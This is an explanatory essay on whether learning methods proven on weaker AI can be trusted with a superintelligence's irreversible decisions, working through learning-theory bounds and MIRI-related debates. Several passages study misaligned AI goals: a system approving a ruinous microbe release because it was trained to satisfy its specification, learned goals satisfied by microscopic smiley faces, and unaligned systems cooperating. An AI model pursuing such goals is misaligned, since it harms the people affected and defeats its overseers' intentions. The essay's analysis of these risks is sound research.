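# Whether learning methods that work for weaker AI can be trusted with a superintelligence's unprecedented decisions

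## The question, and three ways in which training data can be missing

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, and a procedure that does this is an inductive method. A commuter who has caught the 8:10 bus on two hundred mornings is using induction when she expects it again tomorrow. Nearly all current AI systems also depend on induction. Engineers take a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and run an automatic procedure that changes the numbers until the outputs fit many examples. People then use the network on inputs that were not among the examples.

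Today's learning methods work well where new cases resemble old ones and people can notice and fix mistakes. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, worry about decisions that meet neither condition. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than the best humans at almost all intellectual work, might have to make a decision unlike anything in its training, which nobody could check or reverse. Researchers disagree about whether today's methods deserve any trust in such cases, partly because people use the phrase "no training data" for several different problems.

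### How a learner goes beyond its examples

According to *Structure of Intelligence* (1993), David Hume gave the problem of induction its modern form in 1739. People know that fire causes smoke only in the sense that they have consistently seen it do so and assume that it will continue to, and Hume argued that nothing justifies this assumption. His doubt applies equally to every prediction from experience, so it gives no reason to trust an AI system less in one situation than in another. The narrower question about AI is where induction stops working, given that it usually works.

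Part of the answer is inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one way of extending the data over others that fit equally well. For example, a toddler who has met three dogs, all brown, might call a black one "dog" too. The three dogs fit "brown animal" just as well, so the toddler has a bias towards shape over colour.

Many concepts can fit the same labels. Suppose objects differ in three yes-or-no features. There are 2^3 = 8 possible objects and, since a concept can include or exclude each of them, 2^8 = 256 possible concepts. Labels for five of the eight objects still leave 2^3 = 8 concepts that fit every label and disagree about the rest. In Read the Sequences' *Magical Categories*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the same calculation for black-and-white pictures 256 pixels on a side. Each picture has 65,536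 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into two groups. A learner without any bias would need a label for every picture. Learning from labels therefore depends almost entirely on bias, and we cannot tell from the labels whether that bias suits the task.

The training distribution is the range of cases on which engineers trained a system, and how often each kind occurs. For someone who learned to drive in a flat seaside town in summer, it consists of dry streets, plenty of roundabouts and hardly any hills. Distribution shift is a difference between the training cases and the ones that come up in use, such as the driver's first icy mountain pass. Generalisation is how a trained system behaves on cases outside its training, such as how the driver uses the brake when the car begins to slide.

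A shift can be hard to spot. In a much-repeated story, researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and kept another 100 photographs back. The network sorted all of the held-back photographs correctly, but when the Pentagon tried it on other photographs, it did no better than chance. The tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Yudkowsky tells the story as a parable that may or may not be true, and Soares (2015) also calls it a parable in *The Value Learning Problem*, a MIRI technical report, so it is not evidence of how often such failures happen. The held-back photographs did not reveal the problem because they came from the same days as the training set. The usual statistical guarantees assume that new cases come from the same process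 as the old ones, which was not true of the Pentagon's photographs.

### A million choices and one release

Suppose an engineering firm has relied on one AI system for years to make a million choices about pipe diameters, valve settings, alloys and software patches. Engineers could test each choice within days and swap the part if it turned out badly, which they seldom had to do. Then the firm asks the system whether to release an engineered microbe that eats plastic waste and multiplies in seawater. Once the microbe is in the ocean, nobody can get it back.

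This is a pivotal decision, meaning one with very large consequences, good or bad, that nobody can undo. (In AI safety, a "pivotal act" usually means a beneficial one.) How much should the million earlier choices count in favour of the system's answer? The argument that they count for nothing, because the system has no training data on releases, is ambiguous. It could mean that there are no similar cases, that nobody knows the right answers, or that there will be no second attempt. Any one of these can be true without the other two.

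First, the training data may contain no similar cases. Suppose the firm wants a pump made from a newly invented alloy, and nothing in the system's record resembles the alloy. Engineers can still build a prototype, run it until it breaks and know within a week whether the design was sound. The same can be true in mathematics. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had gone unproved for more than 160 years, so there was no earlier proof to copy. Yet a day later, two organisations behind the computer proof-checking language Lean and its library certified the proof, which runs to about 17 million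 lines. A failed attempt would have wasted time but done little other harm.

The proof was arguably not so new, since Claude had presumably trained on thousands of others. The microbe, too, has something in common with every fish farm and sewage works. Similarity is a matter of degree and depends on which features matter, so the problem of bias returns. A learner also can't easily tell which situations its training cases fail to cover, which Soares lists as an open problem. He imagines a system that spends a week querying its operators about wind patterns and another week on differences in elevation, and asks whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers have lost interest.

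Training data can lack right answers even when it contains many similar cases. The firm may have asked its system five thousand times how much extra noise a neighbourhood should accept in exchange for a cheaper pumping station. The cases are much alike, and the firm can refit a station whenever it wants. But it has no set of right answers to check the system's answers against. Residents disagree, and running the station for another year will show how loud it is, not whether the savings justified the noise.

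Yudkowsky gives a starker example on Read the Sequences, the case of Terri Schiavo, an American patient with severe brain damage whose life support was the subject of a long public dispute. No number of pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would teach an AI system whether switching off her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case would not affect how anyone labeled the pictures. Here too, technology had created a case unlike any in the training data. But adding similar cases would not have been enough, because people who knew all the medical facts still disagreed about the answer.

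Having no second attempt is acceptable when there is a long record of similar cases with visible results. A demolition firm gets one try at a cooling tower, but many towers have come down before, and anyone nearby can see whether this one fell where it should. If the firm's system had placed the charges well on a thousand earlier towers, it would be reasonable to let it do so again. Surgeons work under the same condition every day.

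The microbe has no such record. Nobody has released anything like it, there is only one ocean, and whether the release was right would depend on the state of fisheries decades later and on how people weigh them against clean beaches. The gaps also make each other harder to close. Experiments could help make up for the shortage of similar cases, but the most informative one would be to release the microbe. Engineers would learn something from testing it in a sealed tank of seawater, but there would be a distribution shift between the tank and the sea.

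### What counted as weaker AI in late 2026

Throughout its million choices, the firm's system was weaker AI, in the sense that people could still notice its important mistakes and correct them. Weaker AI in this sense can still be better than people at the work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is weaker AI, since its owner can see a lost game and reinstall the previous version. The model that Alpöge used is also weaker AI when it proves theorems, because software could check the result, even though the mathematician James Maynard remarked that no human yet fully understood it. The term is relative, so the same model may not count as weaker AI on a task where its overseers have nothing to check its work against.

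By the end of 2026, the best AI systems had improved a lot on checkable tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates them by how long humans need for the tasks the systems can complete. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites figures from The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

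The models did less well on work that calls for judgement. METR had them design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Even the figure of a working week may overstate what the systems can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that benchmarks favour clearly defined tasks over messy real work. OpenAI's figures for its own research, which a Russian news site relayed in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), support his objection. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step work by themselves, completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from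 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. METR's charts generally show the length of task at which systems succeed in 50% or 80% of attempts. On OpenAI's tasks, the length for 50% success seems to be about three hours or less, compared with roughly forty hours in a working week. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ and OpenAI's staff may have changed what they give agents as the models improved, but a system that fails at most half-day research tasks is not a superintelligence.

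How long that will remain true is uncertain. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports that Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

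### Knowing the right choice and pursuing it

Suppose the microbe is released into the sea and ruins the fisheries. This might be a failure of knowledge, in which the system wrongly predicted that the microbe would die out in cold water. Or it might be a failure of aim, in which the system correctly predicted the collapse but approved the release anyway, because its training had instilled a drive to meet the written specification. In a million earlier choices, the option that met the specification had also been the one that served the firm. The firm's records might look identical in both cases.

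A more intelligent system should make fewer mistakes from lack of knowledge, but it may still pursue the wrong goals, because it can understand what its makers intended without acting on it. Soares gives the example of contraception. People understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, yet they do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent.

If engineers train a system's aims from examples, those aims can go wrong through induction just as beliefs can. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more intelligent machines as their values. Yudkowsky objected that such a system might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would be unlikely to miss a distinction that is trivial to any human. He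 seems right that such a system could tell a microscopic smiley face from a human face, but that ability does not determine which of them count as smiles under its learned goal. Training examples with smiles on one side and frowns, cats and boats on the other do not determine it either. According to Soares, Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

Soares illustrates what goes wrong with such a goal by arranging possible outcomes along three axes: how many human-shaped objects show what looks like happiness, how big those objects are on average, and how much they matter morally. Almost all human experience lies in one small region, where the objects are about two metres tall and matter a great deal. A goal that concerns only the count doesn't constrain size or moral worth, and the highest counts go with objects that are tiny and morally worthless. Yudkowsky observes on Read the Sequences that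 a weak system might never reveal the problem, because it appears to work as long as it can produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers. A stronger system has other ways to produce them. The argument assumes a system that pushes its score as high as it can, and Soares allows that research on systems that push less hard looks promising.

Something similar has happened on a small scale. In 2002, Bird and Layzell reported on a program that was supposed to evolve a circuit design for an oscillator. If it had run on an abstract model of the circuit board, with every feature that people had thought relevant, it would have produced one. On the real board, it instead turned the printed tracks into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines.

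People disagree about how far practical training can handle this. One view, long associated with MIRI, is that inductive methods will fail at pivotal decisions unless researchers first work out a theory of how an AI system should reason and decide. The opposite view is that judgement learned from human examples and feedback will be good enough, because it only has to avoid disasters, not be perfect. An intermediate view is that the methods will carry over if a system can recognise unfamiliar cases and act cautiously in them, and if what it learns on questions people can check also holds for those they can't.

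## What statistical guarantees cover, and where they stop

Learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies when a learner will do well on new cases, offers guarantees for many inductive methods. It also includes proofs that no guarantee is possible in some situations. All sides accept this mathematics but disagree about how far to trust a system in those situations.

### The basic guarantee

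The usual starting point is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In the version in *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), a learner picks a rule h from a fixed set H. Cases come from a probability distribution D, and a loss function measures how badly a rule does on each case. The learner sees only a sample of independent draws from D.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a rule's average loss under D is its error rate, err_D(h). A PAC guarantee then promises that, given enough examples,

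Pr[ err_D(h) ≤ err_D(h*) + ε ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where h* is the best rule in H. "Approximately" refers to ε, the amount by which the learner's rule may be worse than the best one. "Probably" refers to δ, the chance that the learner drew a misleading sample.

How many examples are enough? Suppose that some rule in H makes no mistakes and that the learner picks any rule that fits all m of its examples. A rule with an error rate above ε fits a random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Since H contains |H| rules, the chance that any bad rule survives is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives

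m = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

If a learner chooses from a billion rules, 2,372 examples are enough for 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%. For the learner without any bias, which allows every way of sorting the black-and-white pictures, the same formula gives about 69 times as many examples as there are pictures.

Neural networks fall between these extremes. If a network has a billion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each, there are 2^(16 billion) ways to set them, and the formula requires about 1.1 trillion examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that more refined measures of complexity also often give bounds too loose to explain how well modern networks generalise. Engineers therefore rely mostly on testing the finished network on cases they kept out of training, which gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the size of H.

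Both guarantees require the cases a rule meets in use to come from the same distribution as its training examples, or at least its test examples. The argument above assumed that each example had a chance of at least ε of exposing a bad rule, which is true only if the examples come from the distribution on which the rule's error rate is measured. Examples from flat streets have no guaranteed chance of exposing a rule that does badly on mountain passes.

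### Ten thousand trials without a failure

Suppose the engineering firm tests its system on 10,000 randomly chosen decisions and finds no failures. A system with failure rate p would pass with probability (1 − p)^10,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.03%. The firm can therefore be 95% confident, in the statistical sense, that the failure rate is below 0.03%.

Suppose that one in a million of the firm's decisions is pivotal, and that the system gets all of those wrong and everything else right. Its failure rate is 0.0001%, well below the limit, so the firm's conclusion is true. But the chance that 10,000 random decisions include no pivotal one is 0.999999^10,000, or about 99%, so the system would very likely pass the test.

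Lengthening the test helps only slowly. A test of a million decisions would have about a 37% chance of including no pivotal ones, and the firm would need about three million for a 95% chance of including at least one. To show that the system fails on fewer than 1% of pivotal decisions, the system would have to get 299 of them right in a row, which would take roughly 300 million decisions in all. If the test uses real decisions, the first failure would cause the disaster that the test was meant to prevent.

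The firm could instead measure average harm. If a wrong pivotal decision does a billion times as much damage as a wrong valve, the system above does on average as much harm per decision as 1,000 wrong valves, even though it never gets a valve wrong. Average harm is what the firm cares about, but it is much harder to estimate from a sample, because nearly all of it comes from cases the sample probably doesn't contain.

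### Why every learner needs assumptions

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, show that no learner can extract from its data what it needs for unfamiliar cases in every possible situation.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorems with a simple example. Someone gets a bowl of oatmeal on each of three mornings and guesses beforehand whether it will be tasty. There are 2^3 = 8 possible histories. A learning algorithm here is any rule that turns the record so far into a guess. There are seven possible records (the empty one, two after one day and four after two), so there are 2^7 = 128 algorithms. Each algorithm guesses all three days correctly in exactly one history, two days in three histories, one day in three and none in one. Its error rate, averaged over the eight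 histories, is therefore always one half, and "expect more of the same" does no better than "expect a change".

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent because they perform equally well when averaged over all possible histories. On his reading, choosing the method that did best on held-back data is no more justified than choosing the one that did worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald disagree, and they seem right. The average gives every history equal weight, which amounts to assuming that past cases carry no information about future ones. Learning would be impossible if that were true, but nobody has a reason to assume it.

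A weaker claim still holds: every algorithm fails in some situations where another would succeed. Many standard methods account for this by taking two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of hypotheses to choose from. These methods are then guaranteed to do about as well as the chosen model allows. PAC learning, for example, guarantees a rule nearly as good as h*, but does not guarantee that h* is any good. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise argues that a method can be justified relative to a model, but that no model has an absolute justification.

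This lets the firm make separate assumptions for different kinds of decisions. To trust the system on pipes, the firm needs to assume that steel will behave next year as it did last year, but not that induction works everywhere. The assumption about steel doesn't help with the microbe, so the firm needs other assumptions there.

No usable starting belief is general enough to work in all cases. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains why, with an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose a computer program predicts the next digit in a string of zeros and ones by giving each digit a probability. A second program can run this predictor at every step and write down a digit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor never learns the resulting string. Every predictor that can run on a computer therefore misses some pattern that a computer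 can generate. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that includes all computable hypotheses, avoids this problem only because no computer can carry it out, and Sterkenburg points out that computable approximations lose its universal reliability.

He concludes that people should work out which situations suit a learner's bias and which don't, and that this applies to deep neural networks too. The argument also applies to any learner that someone might build from a better theory of reasoning. Such a theory might help researchers choose better assumptions, but it can't remove the need for them.

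### When new cases come from a different distribution

Assumptions can still be weaker than "the new cases are just like the old ones". Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a spam filter that engineers train on many people's email and then hand to a new user, whose email looks different. Call the original distribution the source, S, and the new one the target, T. For yes-or-no questions, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ every rule h in H satisfies

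err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½ d(S,T) + 4√[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m] + λ.

The first term, err_S(h), is the error rate on the source. Ordinary testing measures this rate, which is tiny for the firm's system.

The term ½ d(S,T) measures how much the source and target distributions differ in ways that rules in H can detect. Any two rules in H disagree on some fraction of source cases and some fraction of target cases. The term is the largest gap between those fractions for any pair of rules, as estimated from samples, so it lies between 0 and 1. Estimating it takes no labels, because we can check whether two rules disagree without knowing which is right.

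The square-root term accounts for error in that estimate. Here m is the number of unlabelled cases from each distribution, and v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. With v = 10, δ = 5% and 10,000 cases from each distribution, this term alone is about 0.57. With a million cases from each, it is about 0.07. The firm has only one microbe, and for m = 1 the term is about 17, which is useless as a limit because an error rate can't exceed 1.

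The last term, λ, is the smallest total error, source plus target, that any single rule in H achieves. If λ is large, no rule in H does well on both, and we can't expect training on the source alone to produce a good rule for the target. Because λ counts wrong answers on target cases, estimating it usually requires labels for at least some of them, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020). For spam, it is reasonable to assume λ is small, because people mostly agree about what spam is. For the microbe, the firm would be assuming that some single rule in H gets both pumps and oceans right.

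A more flexible learner makes that assumption safer but weakens the bound by increasing ½ d(S,T). Suppose all the firm's past decisions were reversible, and consider one rule that approves whatever meets the specification and another that also requires that the decision can be undone. They agree on every past decision and disagree on every release that meets the specification. If H contains both, ½ d(S,T) has its maximum value of 1, and the bound allows any error rate. If H contains no rule that treats irreversible decisions differently, d(S,T) may be small, but λ may be close to 1 if the right answer is to refuse the releases.

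No algorithm is guaranteed to get around this by studying unlabelled examples of the new cases. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that unless d(S,T) and λ are both small, every algorithm without labels from the target fails in some situations. This holds even if the right answer to any given case is the same in both settings.

The proof uses points that lie close together on a line. The learner sees only odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and then has to label the even-numbered ones. In one possible world the even points are all 0, and in another they are all 1. The learner gets exactly the same data in both worlds, so its error rates in the two add up to 1, and at least one of them is half or more. The odd and even points are so close together that d(S,T) is almost zero. A new case can therefore look very much like the old ones and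 still have the opposite answer.

An obvious remedy, giving more weight to the past cases that most resemble the new ones, can help or hurt. In one task described in the same paper, it reduces the error rate on the new cases from 100% to nearly zero, while in another it raises the rate from nearly zero to 100%. With a small change to the construction, the learner cannot tell from its data which of the two tasks it faces.

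These are worst cases, so the lack of a guarantee does not mean a learner will fail. Learners often cope with new kinds of cases, as Ben-David and colleagues say. But when a learner copes without a guarantee, it is because its bias happened to suit the new cases. To trust the firm's system with the microbe, we would need evidence about its bias, and another million pipes would add very little of it.

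### Sampling requirements as well as cases

One problem with the firm's 10,000 trials was that pivotal decisions counted for so little. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a way to change that. Their example is a self-driving car trained to imitate human drivers. One model might be better than another at predicting exactly where people drive on a wide road, but worse in rare emergencies. Its average score may be higher, because emergencies hardly affect the average, even though it is catastrophically worse at driving.

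Their remedy is to replace the single score with a large collection of requirements. Each requirement is a triple (ℓ, D, τ), where ℓ is a loss function, D is a distribution of cases and τ is a threshold for acceptable average loss. One requirement might be to come close enough to human driving on ordinary roads, and another to keep the probability of a collision low in hazardous situations. The requirements come from a population 𝒯, which gives each one a probability. The aim is to find a system with the smallest chance of violating a requirement drawn at random from 𝒯. Beating a threshold by a wide margin earns no extra credit, so smoother driving can't make up for collisions. Hazards can also have a large weight in 𝒯 even if they are rare on the road. This framework is called Aligned-PAC learning, and ordinary PAC learning is the special case with one requirement and no threshold.

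Engineers train on some of the requirements and want to know whether the system also meets the rest. To measure this, the paper scores each requirement by how far the system's average loss exceeds the threshold, squared, or zero if it doesn't exceed it. Let R(h; 𝒯) be the average score over the whole population and R(h; 𝒯_tr) the average over the training requirements. The misalignment gap is

G(h) = R(h; 𝒯) − R(h; 𝒯_tr).

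A large positive gap means that success in training makes the system look better than it is. A small gap is reassuring only if the training score is also small, since a system that commits violations at the same high rate in and outside training has no gap.

Theorem 1 tells engineers how much testing they need to estimate the gap, if all losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1. They draw N fresh requirements from 𝒯 and test the system on k new cases for each. They do the same with N random draws from the training requirements, and subtract one average from the other. The result is within ε of the true gap with probability at least 1 − δ if

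N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up.

For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, ln(4/0.05) is about 4.38, so N is 3,506 and k is 10. Counting both halves, the test takes 70,120 cases. N grows with 1/ε² because the random error in an average of N scores shrinks only with the square root of N. Testing a requirement on only k cases makes violations look larger than they are, by up to 1/(4k) on average, so k can't be too small. The paper also gives a method that needs fewer cases for small ε, and proves that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

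The numbers would be the same for a pocket calculator and a superintelligence, because the theorem assumes nothing about how the system works or was trained. The theorem does require that the system be fixed before the test. If engineers keep adjusting it until it passes, they need new requirements each time or a more complicated analysis.

The 0.1 is the accuracy of the estimate, not a failure rate. Suppose the system has a perfect training score and an estimated gap of zero. Its true population score could still be 0.1, so it could violate a tenth of all requirements as badly as possible. For a tighter limit, the paper has a pass-or-fail test much like the zero-failure calculation above. If a system passes 600 random requirements, each with 35 cases, engineers can be 95% confident that it violates at most 1% of the population by more than 0.1. The zero-failure calculation would require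 only about 300 requirements, but this test needs more because 35 cases are guaranteed only about a 50% chance of catching a violation of that size.

### A requirement with no weight

Suppose the engineering firm adopts this method. Its staff write thousands of requirements about burst pipes, stuck valves, brittle alloys and insecure software, and the system meets all the ones it trained on and all 3,506 fresh ones. But nobody has written a requirement about releasing things that can't be taken back, so that requirement has probability zero in 𝒯 and will never be drawn. Violating it also adds nothing to R(h; 𝒯), so even the true gap, not just the estimate, can be zero for a system that would approve every harmful release. The theorem is still correct. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that all their guarantees are relative to the chosen population.

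Giving the missing requirement a small weight isn't much better. If its probability is one in a million, 3,506 draws have about a 0.35% chance of including it. At one in a hundred, it would come up about 35 times, but a total violation would add at most 0.01 to the score, well within the 0.1 margin of error. The firm would do better to test the requirement separately.

A separate test solves the problem of weight, but it needs a distribution of releases to try and a loss function to score them. The engineers can simulate releases or use sealed tanks, but the guarantee then covers only simulations and tanks. Someone also has to know whether a release was right in order to score it.

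Missing requirements may be easier to find than this example suggests. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose that an AI agent could write requirements and search for gaps by studying how candidate systems fail. An agent searching a biotechnology project for dangers would probably think of irreversible releases. But Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua warn that the agent and the system under test may share blind spots, which the test would not reveal.

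The firm might also write a broader requirement, such as that the system must ask people before doing anything that can't be undone. It could test this on thousands of small cases, such as deleting the only copy of a file, felling an old tree or knocking down a listed wall. People can judge those cases, and the firm can give the requirement as much weight as it likes. If the system passes, it may have learned to be careful with anything that can't be undone, or only with files, trees and walls. The test results would be the same either way. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open when success on training requirements extends to new ones, even if the new ones come from the same population. A release into the ocean may lie outside that population.

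## The view that practical methods will fail without a theory of reasoning

Engineers who can't guarantee that a system will work usually test it, fix what breaks and test again. Researchers at MIRI have long argued that this approach will fail with a superintelligence. They think people must understand how an AI system reasons before trusting it with anything like the microbe. They tried to develop a theory of such reasoning, which they called highly reliable agent design. According to *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, this theory would show how to design agents that reason well and behave as intended "even in situations never envisioned by the programmers".

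### What the theory would cover

In *My current thoughts on MIRI's “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017), Daniel Dewey describes the programme as an attempt to give a complete and principled account of reasoning and decision-making. Dewey led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, which had given MIRI a grant.

One of the topics he lists is logical uncertainty. The 10^100th digit of π follows from the definition of π, so a reasoner that obeyed the standard rules of probability would have to be certain whether it is a 7. But nobody can work out the digit, so a probability of one in ten seems more sensible. MIRI wanted rules for assigning such probabilities. It also wanted a decision theory for agents that others can copy or predict, and a way for an agent to reason reliably about a similar agent that has too much computing power for it to simulate.

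The programme also included work on induction. Solomonoff induction treats the predictor as outside the world it predicts, but a real AI system runs on hardware inside that world. MIRI looked for a theory of induction that accounts for this and is safe from malign hypotheses. These hypotheses predict well in ordinary cases but wrongly in selected important ones, in ways that benefit some agent.

Together, the results would fully describe an ideal agent, though no computer could run it efficiently. The closest existing model is AIXI, a mathematical agent that predicts by Solomonoff induction and picks the actions it expects to earn the most reward.

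### Taylor's five steps

In early 2017 Jessica Taylor, then a MIRI researcher, described the main worry behind this work, and MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) pointed readers to her account. She distinguishes two kinds of reasoning in an AI system. Top-level reasoning follows procedures that the designers understand. Those procedures produce subsystem reasoning, which the designers by default don't understand step by step. In AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, the top level includes a search through possible moves and the method that trained the neural network. The network's own evaluation of a move is subsystem reasoning.

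AlphaGo's top-level algorithm explains most of its play. That might not be true of a program that learns to play video games by breeding players, keeping those with the highest scores and combining them into new ones. The designers understand the breeding process, but Taylor argues that with enough computing power it would produce players that plan for themselves, and that these players' reasoning would come to dominate the system.

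The reasoning that worries her is good consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing actions by working out where they will lead. People do this when they plan a career, predict how a town will react to a new road or save money for a purpose they haven't settled on yet. Her argument runs as follows:

1. The first AI systems that can carry out pivotal acts will be good at consequentialist reasoning.
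2. The usual way of developing AI will not put this reasoning at the top level.
3. So, if development takes its usual course, these systems will have it only in their subsystems.
4. Consequentialist reasoning in a subsystem comes with a more or less random goal, which will not match human interests.
5. So the usual course leads to powerful systems with the wrong goals, and to catastrophe.

A "random" goal can still be related to training. A system could behave well in training while pursuing any of many goals that good behaviour serves. The fourth step is therefore the claim that learning's inductive bias does not particularly favour the goal people wanted over the others that fit the training record. A theory would help by bringing the reasoning up to the top level, where designers could see and direct it. They would still have to give the system the right goal, and Taylor says that the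 programme does not solve that problem.

In a comment on her argument, Soares narrowed his claim. He thought people could build a highly capable AI system without understanding good reasoning. If they could not, he would worry less, presumably because nobody could then build a dangerous system in ignorance. He claimed only that good reasoning has a short description, and that designers who know it could make the important reasoning transparent instead of leaving it in black boxes. Another commenter expected the reasoning inside advanced systems to be a heap of tricks with no simple, complete description, in which case there may be no short theory to find.

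### Objections to the steps

Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor had led to the write-up, doubted the first premise most. AlphaGo reasons about the consequences of moves but has no concept of consequences in the physical world. The first systems capable of pivotal acts might likewise reason well only within certain domains, though he granted that some domains may be broad enough to be dangerous. Taylor shared some of his doubt and thought the answer depended on how much of an advantage general reasoning gives a project, and on whether safer projects could offset that advantage with more resources.

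In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a later edition of a list he published in 2022, Yudkowsky answers that no safe, narrow system could carry out a pivotal act, meaning one that stops everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work.) His example, which he says he doesn't advocate, is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on. An AI able to do that would have to find plans that people could not, in a world full of people trying to stop it.

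This makes the first premise plausible for acts of that size. But someone can also ask a narrow system to make a pivotal decision. The firm's system could approve the microbe just because it lacks facts about fisheries, without any long-term plan of its own, and a theory of reasoning would not supply those facts.

The second premise has held up well. In 2017 Taylor saw reasons for and against it: theory usually lags behind practice, but methods such as AlphaGo's search already handled some logical uncertainty without a full theory. In *What just happened?* (2026), a retrospective on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), Richard Ngo writes that AGI is much closer and that the field has learned nothing fundamentally new about intelligence on the way. If he is right, much of the reasoning that matters now happens where Taylor feared it would. That also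 makes her remedy harder to apply, because a theory of ideal agents is useful only if it fits the systems people build.

Cotton-Barratt had mixed views on the fourth premise. He first thought that training, by selecting for good performance, would often push the goal towards something reasonable, but the example of Solomonoff induction made him less sure. Taylor answered that selection does little to narrow down the final goal, because very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and influence, which help with almost anything. She still thought it possible, though not likely, that a goal would match the task if the system's survival in training depended directly on how well it did the task.

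In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith raises a different doubt. Image classifiers make mistakes that no human would make, yet they can be reliable enough for practical use even outside their training distribution. Carlsmith finds it plausible that a powerful AI system could likewise have a tangle of alien drives and still behave safely enough. He has a point, since a strange goal can still lead to the right choice nearly every time. How reassuring that is depends on how much harm the remaining cases do. A classifier that mislabels one photograph in a thousand does little harm, but the firm has only one ocean and could not try again on another after a mistake.

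Cotton-Barratt also objected that wrong goals were likely to lead to catastrophe only if the systems were extremely powerful. Taylor replied that any system capable of a pivotal act would be that powerful. Cotton-Barratt wasn't convinced, because he thought acts that make the world stable might become possible before acts that destroy it, and that perhaps no single system would ever be able to do either. Taylor agreed that the argument is more complicated when there are many AI systems. The worry then is that systems with different goals, none of them aligned with human values, would find a way to cooperate.

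### Small mistakes and visible failures

Dewey's summary of MIRI's case is simpler than Taylor's. According to Dewey, MIRI argues that people won't be able to intervene in many advanced AI systems once the systems become capable enough, and that without a satisfying account of reasoning, developers will make many mistakes, of which even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic.

In a reply to Dewey, Soares called this a decent summary but reworded the last point. He meant choices that look small early on but later make a system extremely hard to align. The programming language C, for example, marks the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing its length at the start. That looked like a minor decision in the early 1970s, but it was still a major source of security holes decades later.

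Soares did not expect most serious flaws to cause a catastrophe. He wrote that a flawed system would most likely not work, though it might also be so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to use it. If a careful team asked him how its project would fail, his two main guesses would be that the team never manages to build AGI, or that it can see its system is misaligned but can't find a solution in a reasonable time.

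This is more modest than Taylor's fifth step and easier to believe. But a visible failure prevents harm only if the developers stop, and other developers may not. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, so a careful team that stopped would not protect anyone for long.

### Dewey's doubts about complete theories

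Dewey agreed with MIRI, mostly for the same reasons, that existing theories such as AIXI are unsatisfying. But he found no case in which a set of axioms that fully describes some aspect of reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI and Solomonoff induction, the theories closest to such a description, had not done so either, although two accomplished researchers told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration.

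One reason he saw was that an ideal method may need far too much computing power, and a practical approximation may lose the properties that made the ideal method attractive, as happens with Solomonoff induction. Another was that the theory may use the wrong concepts. For example, someone might show that a neural network approximates Solomonoff induction and still learn nothing about when the network fails.

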